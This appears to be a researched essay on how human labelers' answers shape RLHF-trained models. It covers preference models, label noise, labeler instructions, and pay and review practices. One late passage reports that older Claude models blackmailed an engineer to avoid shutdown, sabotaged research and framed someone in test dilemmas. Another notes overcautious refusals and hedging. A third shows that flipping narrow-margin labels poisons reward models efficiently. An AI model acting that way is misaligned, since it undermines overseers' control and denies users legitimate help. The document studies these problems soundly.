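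Suppose a delivery vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin. In one clip it makes three moves, collects two coins and stops six moves from its destination. In another it makes three moves, collects nothing and stops two moves away. The first clip has the better partial return, −1 against −3. But when the rest of the trip is included, the second is two points ahead, so it has less regret. If people choose by regret and the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return, it will learn the wrong values even from sincere answers.

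When people's answers don't fit the model used to interpret them, most researchers look for a more accurate model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, instead tried to make people fit the model. They taught participants how a delivery game awards points, then asked them to compare clips.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
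|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed each clip's partial return or regret | 39 to 43 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught people to calculate one of them and choose by it | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | Yes (p < 0.01) |
| Taught this in one game, then used another | 10 | Yes (p < 0.01) | No |
| Changed only the question | 9 | Yes (p < 0.05) | Not significant |
| Changed only the question, in a game with random events | 10 | Not tested | Not significant |

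People followed the displayed numbers even though nobody told them to. The training was more realistic than displaying numbers, because a developer doesn't normally know the true rewards and so can't display them. But learning to calculate regret and then learning a second game seems to have tired people out. Those who had learned regret reported more difficulty focusing and following the method than those who had learned partial return.

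Changing the question was the easiest intervention and had the smallest effect. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved people toward partial return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" was meant to move them toward regret. In the game with random events, a question aimed at a third preference model significantly moved people toward regret instead, so developers can't assume that a new wording will have the intended effect.

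In most of these experiments, the algorithm also learned rewards that led to near-optimal play more often. The main exception was the group trained to use partial return in the original game, whose answers produced worse results than the control group's.

The p-values from the smaller experiments overstate the strength of the evidence, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treated up to 500 comparisons per group as the sample when only nine or ten people had made them. They also excluded 19 of 49 people from the training experiment and 33 of 60 from the one that changed only the question, for failing checks of attention or understanding. The training exclusions included nine of 19 people in the control group but only one of 11 in the regret group. Learning about regret may have helped people understand the game, which would make it hard to tell whether they had learned a new way of choosing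 or just understood the game better.

Critics could object that this trains people to suit the machine. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how a person uses her values to choose between clips, not the values themselves. That is easy to accept in a game where the instructions set what a coin is worth. But someone who rates medical advice or jokes brings her own, perhaps half-formed, values, and training her to consider only immediate outcomes could change what she thinks matters.

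The labeler's role determines how serious the objection is. If she stands in for the designers, learning their method is part of the job. But if she has authority as a representative of the public, as in Coyne's third role, a developer who coaches her on what to consider is influencing a vote that is supposed to constrain the developer.

Some interventions may only make an ambiguous question clearer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues give the example of a lottery, where winning is better than losing but buying a ticket is still a poor decision. The retailer's overseer faces a similar ambiguity if she learns that a customer whose case she is reviewing was a fraudster. Paying him had a bad outcome, but it may have been the right decision given what the assistant knew. If the retailer asks about the outcome and the decision separately, she can answer both questions sincerely.

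Labelers also need some idea of what the system can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* uses the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver, but a car trained to prefer it may go over the edge if it drives imperfectly. In the paper's human study, priming people with different beliefs about a system's abilities significantly changed their preferences.

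A labeler who prefers the clip of the cliff route may still mark the inland one as better because she doubts the car's abilities. She is then fitting her answer to what the car will learn. If she was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the question could mean which route the car should take, which would make her answer sincere, or which clip shows better driving, which would make it strategic.

### How labelers express doubt

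Labeling forms offer few ways to hedge, and options that look similar can have different effects. In Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' method, "no preference" counts as half a vote for each clip, which trains the reward model to score them equally. They left out every "can't tell" answer, much as Christiano and colleagues left out pairs that people couldn't compare. An unsure labeler therefore influences the model if she chooses "no preference" instead of "can't tell."

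Balagopalan and colleagues' labelers could answer only "yes" or "no." When people were judging, they often labeled close calls "no violation," so their doubts made the labels more lenient but weren't recorded. Having 20 labels per item recovers part of this information, but an even split could mean either that all the labelers were guessing or that each half was sure of its answer.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) cites survey research in which answers shifted dramatically once people could say "I don't know." Without that option, many people may have picked an answer only to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. A labeling form that lacks it probably collects similar answers.

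Free text gives a fuller picture of labelers' doubts. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked 30 crowd workers to rate the fairness of a job advertisement and a beauty advertisement. The workers then highlighted passages, tagged them with parts of their own identity, such as gender or class, and explained how these had shaped their judgment. This process, which the researchers call reflexive annotating, took an average of 32 minutes for the two short texts, including some preparatory exercises.

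Some workers expressed uncertainty or acknowledged the limits of their experience. One said she tended to overlook the needs of disabled people because she had no first-hand understanding of them. Another had called the job advertisement "very fair," but on reflection noticed that its requirement for native English speakers could exclude fluent bilingual speakers. A developer could learn more from that reason than from the rating, because the reason also applies to other job advertisements.

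Others wrote very little, and one explanation was just the word "Women." Arzberger and colleagues call this "strategic withdrawal" and interpret it as a choice not to spend more effort or emotion on the task. Here "strategic" means saving effort, not steering the model. The interpretation is uncertain, because a short answer may also come from someone who assumes that the reader will understand. One worker said in an interview that she had left out her approval of a passage because she thought it was obvious.

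The study had no control group, so it can't show how much doubt the same people would have expressed on an ordinary form. Participants had to reflect on themselves and give reasons, which can produce more qualified answers whether or not a model will learn from them, as research on accountability found. One worker said she had been uncomfortable sharing intimate information until she was reassured that the recruitment platform wouldn't share her data. This suggests that what happens to an answer affects how much people disclose, though her concern was privacy.

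None of these studies tested whether knowing what their labels are for changes how often people hedge. They do show that the labeling form and the instructions strongly affect how much doubt a developer sees, so a fair comparison would need to give the same options to people who know the purpose and people who don't.

### Labels that change without a reason

Labels may be too unstable to reveal any strategy. Ghafouri and colleagues examined two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, in which people had scored AI responses or the harmfulness of requests on a 100-point scale. They compared the scores that the same person had given to the same or similar material. In PRISM, 19.9% of these pairs of scores differed by at least 15 points. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" three times, at 10, 50 and 100.

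The figure for PluriHarms was 35.7%, but this overstates the instability. The researchers found that four of the seven pairs of requests differed in how harmful they were, so people had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs that meant the same thing, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. One labeler gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls, and 0 to an equivalent request in different words.

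Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases where someone gave conflicting scores to an identical exchange. They judged that 25 reflected no real preference, as with "Hello," and that 14 reflected a preference formed on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model could seem either balanced or evasive, and the same person scored it 87 and 54. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real view that hadn't yet settled.

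The more consistent half of PluriHarms labelers rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the less consistent half did, and excluding highly inconsistent labelers changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The scale could explain part of this, since someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Still, a developer comparing two groups could mistake a difference in consistency for a difference in values.

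Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether labelers notice when someone changes their answers. The study adapted experiments on choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that a researcher has swapped their choice for another option. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI responses and explained their choices. Four times per participant, the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had selected.

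Participants detected only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none. One participant picked an explanation of why Lucifer is called the "morning star." After the swap, the participant praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information," although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The original choices may still have reflected real preferences. Participants could no longer see both responses, and someone can have a real preference between two unfamiliar paragraphs and forget it a minute later. Some people who missed a swap gave reasons that matched their original choice. Choice blindness also doesn't corrupt ordinary training data, because the developer records the first click. Wu would have had to ask people to make the same choice twice to measure how stable their choices were.

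The experiment is more troubling for researchers who want to know why people answered as they did. If labelers can sincerely defend a choice they never made, they may also give a plausible story instead of their actual motive when asked whether they were trying to steer a model. Researchers would need to infer strategy from patterns in the answers.

Wu also trained reward models on data with some labels deliberately reversed. Reversing 10% of the labels lowered a model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, too little for most developers to notice. Reversing the 30% of labels with the narrowest margins changed which response the smaller model preferred in 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the reversed labels were on clear-cut pairs. A labeler who changed her answers only in close calls, where the changes would be hard to fault, could therefore do more damage than the number of changes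 suggests.

### Separating a deliberate shift from noise

Purely random errors make a strategic shift harder to see, but they don't create one if researchers randomly assign enough people to two groups and the errors are equally common in both, because they then affect both averages alike. But knowing what a label is for might also change how carefully people answer, which could make errors more common in one group.

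Suppose careful labelers would approve 80% of refund requests, and careless ones would approve half at random. If 40% of the answers are careless in a group that hasn't been told about the predictor, that group will approve 68% of requests. If learning about the predictor makes people more careful, so that only 10% of the informed group's answers are careless, that group will approve 77%. The nine-point difference comes from greater care alone, without anyone changing her view or trying to steer the predictor, but it looks like a change in policy.

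Ghafouri and colleagues recommend giving labelers some items again later, reworded or in a different order. If labelers who were told the purpose of the questions answer the repeated items more consistently than those who weren't, greater care may explain at least part of the difference between the two groups' average answers.

Consistency alone doesn't show whether informed labelers are answering strategically or have understood the question differently, because someone who thinks the question is about what the policy should be may also answer consistently. Researchers could check by asking another group directly for a policy. If the informed group's answers match that group's, people have probably reinterpreted the question. If its answers are more extreme, exaggeration becomes more likely.

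The researchers could then vary the predictor's starting estimate. In the earlier example, an overseer who wanted a leniency of 6 did best to answer 10, because the predictor started at 2 and moved only halfway toward her answer. If it started at 10, her best answer would be 2. Someone who was only being more careful, or answering a policy question, would answer 6 both times.

| Explanation | Consistency on repeated items | Average answer when the predictor starts at 2 or at 10 |
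|---|---|---|
| Random error | Low in both groups | The same |
| Greater care | Higher in the informed group | The same |
| A different understanding of the question | Similar in both groups | The same |
| Steering | Similar in both groups | Higher when it starts at 2, lower when it starts at 10 |

This test helps distinguish steering from anchoring, because anchoring to a predictor that starts at 2 should lower people's answers. If their answers go up instead, steering is a much better explanation. Participants would need to understand how the predictor learns and care what it does afterwards. Otherwise, the test could miss people who would steer a system that mattered to them.

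Such an experiment would also need many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in approvals from 50% to 55%, researchers need about 1,600 independent answers in each group. If half of all answers are coin tosses, the observed rise shrinks to 2.5 points and they need about 6,300 in each group. Several answers from one person aren't fully independent, so researchers would need either even more answers or many people who each give only a few.

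## What paid labelers are told, and what shapes their answers

Paid labelers work from written instructions. Before they read a case, the developer has usually told them what to do when in doubt and whose view to give. Developers published some of these instructions in 2022 and 2023, and journalists have obtained parts of later ones.

### Three sets of instructions

The contractors who evaluated InstructGPT, OpenAI's RLHF-trained versions of GPT-3, had to judge whether each response was helpful, truthful and harmless. Ouyang and colleagues published excerpts from the evaluation instructions and described how the training instructions differed.

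Anthropic gave its workers much less guidance. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes conversations in which a model produced two responses at each turn and a worker picked the more helpful and honest one. The researchers mostly let workers decide what counted as helpful and hoped their varied views would make up for less checking.

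In February 2023, after complaints that ChatGPT was politically biased, OpenAI released part of the guidelines for the people who rated its responses. OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) explains the raters' work. The guidelines dated from July 2022, and OpenAI updated them that December, according to Kopytoff's *‘I can’t answer that’* (2023). The passages on political topics appear in The Verge's *As conservatives criticize ‘woke AI,’ here are ChatGPT’s rules*.

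The table draws on the published excerpts and on the companies' accounts of how they worked with labelers.

| | InstructGPT evaluations | Anthropic's helpfulness task | ChatGPT guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the excerpts mention that answers teach a model? | No | Yes | No |
| Where can labelers offer a rule or reason? | A shared chat room | A Slack channel | Weekly meetings |
| What should they do when in doubt? | Skip very unclear tasks, and mark some close calls as ties | Press a button near the middle | Raise questions at the meetings |
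| Whose view should they give? | The user's, within the company's priorities | Their own | The company's |

Anthropic was the most open with workers about the effect of their answers. Its longer instructions asked them to press a button near the middle if two responses were equally good or bad, especially if both had serious problems. This would "help us to avoid teaching the AI any sort of bad behavior." The instructions also warned them several times not to reward the model for false claims.

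Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison in which a worker expressed the weakest available preference and weighted the rest equally. Pressing the most emphatic button therefore had no more effect on training than pressing a milder one that still counted, but a worker could keep a pair of responses out of training by pressing a button near the middle of the scale.

Pressing a middle button is sincere if the worker sees little difference between the two responses. But suppose one response contains a single made-up statistic and the other contains three. A worker who clearly prefers the first might still press a middle button to avoid teaching the model that making up a statistic is acceptable. This strategic answer would probably backfire, because the reward model learns only which response is better. A firm choice would have taught it that three made-up statistics are worse than one.

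Bai and colleagues didn't test whether the sentence about teaching changed anyone's answers. A developer could easily test this by showing such a sentence to a random half of its workers and comparing the two groups' answers.

OpenAI explained in its 2023 post that its models "generalize from this reviewer feedback," but the post was addressed to the public. In borderline cases, OpenAI asked InstructGPT's labelers which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. This question keeps labelers focused on the case at hand. An earlier question had asked them to judge whether a response was potentially harmful, but Ouyang and colleagues dropped it because it required too much speculation about how people would use the response.

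### Who writes the general rule

InstructGPT's evaluators usually had to rate a truthful and harmless response above a more helpful one. The exception was a response that was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, as long as the task wasn't in a high-stakes area such as medicine or loan applications. For example, a detailed travel plan with a small error could be rated above a vague but accurate one.

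This is a general instruction with a hedge, like one the retailer's overseer might write about late refunds. But the researchers wrote it. The labeler stands in for them, as in the first of Coyne's three roles, and only has to judge how helpful, truthful and harmless each response is. Similarly, if the retailer hired 40 contractors to apply the overseer's refund policy, a predictor trained on their answers would learn her policy, including the effects of any exception she forgot.

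Ouyang and colleagues also told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The researchers describe the latter two as what they "really care about." They had postponed the difficult question of when a model should refuse a request, and they saw a risk that a model trained to refuse could turn down harmless requests too.

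The training answers therefore differed from the researchers' priorities, partly because of what the model might learn from them. A single overseer who did this without saying so would be answering strategically, but here the developer made the choice openly. The resulting models usually did what users asked, even when that could cause harm.

Labelers who notice a gap in the rules can raise it in a chat room or meeting, and may suggest a new rule. Their suggestion affects the model only if the company adopts it and labelers then apply it. Anthropic let some workers contribute more directly by rewriting responses. The researchers recorded each rewrite as better than the original, but these edits affected less than 10% of the data from the project's last phase.

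OpenAI explained in 2023 that it couldn't predict every request, so it gave reviewers broad categories instead of detailed instructions for each one. Reviewers had to apply the categories to the responses they rated, and the model then generalized from their ratings to new requests. The model's behavior can depart from the company's rule at either step. Under the guidelines, ChatGPT should write an argument for using more fossil fuels "without qualifiers" if asked. The Verge reports that right-wing news outlets had complained that it refused to do so. But OpenAI may have added this example in response to such refusals, since it updated the guidelines after ChatGPT's release.

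Some later guidelines seem to leave labelers less to decide. *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids* (Willison, 2025) quotes a Reuters report on a leaked Meta document of more than 200 pages that defines acceptable chatbot behavior for staff and contractors. Surge AI, a data-labeling company whose contractors help train models such as Anthropic's Claude, last updated its safety guidelines in July 2024, according to Futurism. Blum (2025) quotes a rule from them that labelers should mark claims about AI taking over the world as unrelated to safety. A labeler who thinks such claims are dangerous still has to mark them as unrelated, so the developer can't learn her view from her label.

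Other projects collect examples of work without stating the rules behind them. In 2026 OpenAI and its partner Handshake AI asked contractors for documents, spreadsheets and other files from real work, along with the request that led to each one. They wanted "concrete outputs" instead of abstract task descriptions, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*. An accountant can submit a finished spreadsheet without explaining what makes it good, so the model has to infer that from the file and the request.

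### How instructions leave a mark on the data

Instructions can also influence answers in unintended ways. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets for testing how well models understand language. Paid workers had written the test items after reading instructions that contained a few examples. For each dataset, the researchers found the most common wording pattern in the examples and counted how often it appeared in the workers' writing.

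On average, the pattern appeared in 73% of the examples and about 61% of what the workers wrote. In a set of questions about how long events last, all three examples used the words "how long," and so did 88% of the workers' questions, although the workers could have written "for how much time." In five datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' writing than in the examples. In one of these, a reading test, 36% of the examples and nearly 60% of the workers' questions asked for a name in much the same words.

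Some of this similarity could come from the task itself, but when Parmar and colleagues had people write questions for two of the datasets without seeing any examples, the pattern was substantially less common.

Models trained on such data can fail when the wording changes. For seven of the datasets, the researchers trained models only on items that followed the pattern. The smaller models scored an average of 55.9 out of 100 on new items with the pattern and 42.2 on items without it. Much of that gap comes from one dataset, where the score fell by 44 points. Without that dataset, the average drop is about 9 points. The larger models dropped by 4.5 points. When the researchers trained on all the items, the gaps shrank to 4 points for the smaller models and 1.4 for the larger ones.

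These workers were writing test items, so the results apply better to people who write rules than to people who press buttons. If every example in the retailer's instructions involves a late courier, its contractors may write exceptions for late couriers and forget customers who were in the hospital. A researcher who counts general statements in the contractors' answers could then be counting the retailer's ideas instead of the contractors' own.

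Instructions to raters can have unintended effects too. OpenAI told InstructGPT's labelers to reward humility about what a model knows, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the model hedged too much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. A firm preference for cautious responses would have had this effect even if the labelers never hedged themselves.

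### From labeling guidelines to written principles

If a company writes the rules anyway, it can try to train the model on them directly. In May 2024 OpenAI published the first draft of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Parts of it came from documents OpenAI had already used for RLHF, and researchers and data labelers were to use it to create new training data (OpenAI, *Large Language Model Spec*, 2024). The company also planned to explore how far models could learn from the document itself (OpenAI, *Introducing the Model Spec*). By October 2025 it was training its models to follow the principles, though its products didn't yet fully reflect them (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025).

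A public document lets people outside the company object to the rules themselves. OpenAI had already argued in 2023 that many decisions about default behavior and its limits should be made collectively. Asking the public about default behavior means asking them directly for a policy, as in the survey question about the park.

Written principles still leave borderline cases. When the specific rules in the Model Spec don't settle a case, OpenAI expects the general aims in the preamble to help.

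Anthropic's Constitutional AI method relies less on labelers. *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way* explains that a model interprets a list of principles and provides the feedback that people would otherwise give. One early principle was to choose the most helpful, honest and harmless response. Anthropic's constitution for Claude now sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared training on examples of good behavior with training that also conveys the reasons for it. Older Claude models sometimes misbehaved in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to prevent a shutdown. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it then misbehaved in three tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

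| Extra training | Tokens | Average misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite to fit the constitution | not given | 19% |

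The model behaved well in every example that posed a dilemma like those in the tests. To get responses with more reasoning, the researchers had the model write them with extra instructions, such as to acknowledge uncertainty and respect established rules. They removed these instructions before training.

The advice examples looked much less like the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only had to give advice. They still worked as well as about 28 times as much data that closely resembled the tests. The model trained on them also did best on a broader audit of its behavior, while training on lookalike dilemmas improved the test results but not the audit results. But the advice format wasn't enough without the final step, in which Claude rewrote each response to fit the relevant part of the constitution. Without that step, misbehavior was almost as common as with no extra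 training.

In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Anthropic has used these methods on every Claude model it has released since Opus 4.5.

For the retailer, this suggests recording the overseer's reason along with her decision. Ellis and Huang's experiment gave less support to general instructions, since a written prompt helped an agent no more than two well-chosen past choices did. The results may differ because their agent faced new lotteries much like the old ones, while Claude had to apply advice about other people's dilemmas to its own behavior.

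However, Claude wrote these reasons, using a document that people had prepared. Labelers' reasons may be less useful, especially if labelers can sincerely defend choices they never made, as the participants in Wu's experiment did. The responses with more reasoning may also have been better in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work, that they tested mainly small and medium-sized models from one company, and that good test results can't rule out misbehavior in other situations.

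Their work also shows how a predictor of human ratings can fail in unfamiliar cases. When the researchers used the preference model from their RLHF training to select the examples of good behavior, the result was even worse than the 15% they got by asking a language model to remove examples of misbehavior. They think the preference model was poorly calibrated for these dilemmas. Most of the data for Claude 4's safety training had come from ordinary chats, which evidently didn't prepare the model for situations where it acts on its own.

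### Review, pay and effort

Labelers also have to satisfy the people who review their work. Ouyang and colleagues selected contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement. A candidate who sincerely ranked responses differently was less likely to get the job. Selection can therefore remove a point of view from the data even when every labeler answers honestly.

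The screening doesn't seem to have made the team more uniform. The contractors who passed it agreed with one another 73% of the time, compared with 77% in a separate group who hadn't taken it. A reward model predicted the choices of labelers outside its training data almost as well as those of the labelers it learned from (69.6% against 72.4%). Individual labelers apparently had little effect on the predictor, perhaps because they shared instructions or because people tend to agree about what makes a good response.

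Reviewing labelers' work can also change how they answer once they have the job. Bai and colleagues describe a common method in which researchers label some items themselves and score workers on how well they match. Suppose a contractor would pay a refund but thinks there is a 70% chance that her supervisor refused it. If she wants a high score, she should refuse it too.

Anthropic judged its workers mainly by the quality of their writing and didn't use agreement scores to choose them. When workers reviewed one another's conversations, those who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, so paying for agreement would encourage workers to avoid hard cases, where a predictor may need their answers most. The researchers later found that they agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

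Paying per task can also discourage careful answers. Anthropic paid workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk this way, but could pay those from Upwork, a freelancing site, by the hour. Its main team had about 15 people from each site, and the Mechanical Turk workers usually supplied 80% to 85% of the comparisons each week. They chose to do more work, and per-task pay encouraged quicker conversations. If a task pays $3 and takes 12 minutes, a worker earns $15 an hour. Spending another three minutes explaining an exception would reduce that to $12.

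Extra work changed people's labels in an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). The 2,784 participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Those randomly assigned to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong figures. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, while people who were skeptical of AI caught more errors.

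The figures in that experiment were either right or wrong, so the results don't show how effort affects judgments about values. But if a labeling form asks for an explanation only when labelers make an exception, they will probably make too few. Developers who want labelers to hedge should make hedging as easy as giving a plain answer.

Telling people to be careful may not be enough. Anthropic asked workers to fact-check specific claims and warned them that the model made up websites, but the workers often preferred responses with links that didn't work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the Communications Workers of America union, lists time pressure and unclear evaluation metrics among the problems US data workers face.

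Some labelers save effort by having AI do the work. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for this. Agencies that manage more than 10,000 contractors now check for it, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026). Neither report establishes how common the practice is. When it goes unnoticed, the developer trains its model on another model's prediction of what a person would say.

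### Labelers with a reason to steer

Some contractors believe they are training their own replacements. Business Insider (2026) describes an OpenAI project that pays freelancers at least $50 an hour to create material about their own occupations. One of them said, "We all were aware that we were basically training AI to replace us." This belief would give them a motive to do the work badly on purpose, but the quotation is not evidence that any of them did.

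Any one labeler would also have little to gain from sabotage. Suppose a contractor training a model alone could delay her replacement by a year by giving bad answers. If she were instead one of 1,000 equal contributors, and the effect were proportional, she would delay it by about nine hours and risk losing a job that pays $50 an hour. Carelessness may be a more common problem than sabotage if sharing the training makes labelers feel less responsible, as it seemed to do with the Frankfurt dictators.

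A labeler might instead want to push a model toward her own political views. OpenAI's guidelines told reviewers not to favor any political group, which would rule out both deliberate steering and unconscious bias. The guidelines aren't evidence that any reviewer was favoring one.

None of these studies and reports documents a labeler who misreported her view to change what a model learned. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because none of the researchers tested for it. Beck and colleagues used a task with correct answers, and Bai and colleagues judged workers mainly on their writing. News reports about labelers often rely on a few interviews. The Guardian, for example, spoke to ten of the thousands of people who rate Google's AI products, according to a passage quoted in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025).

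Steering would also be hard to spot in the data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons each had only one labeler, so there was no second answer to check against. Even with a second answer, a deliberate misreport would have looked like ordinary disagreement, because the contractors disagreed with one another more than a quarter of the time.
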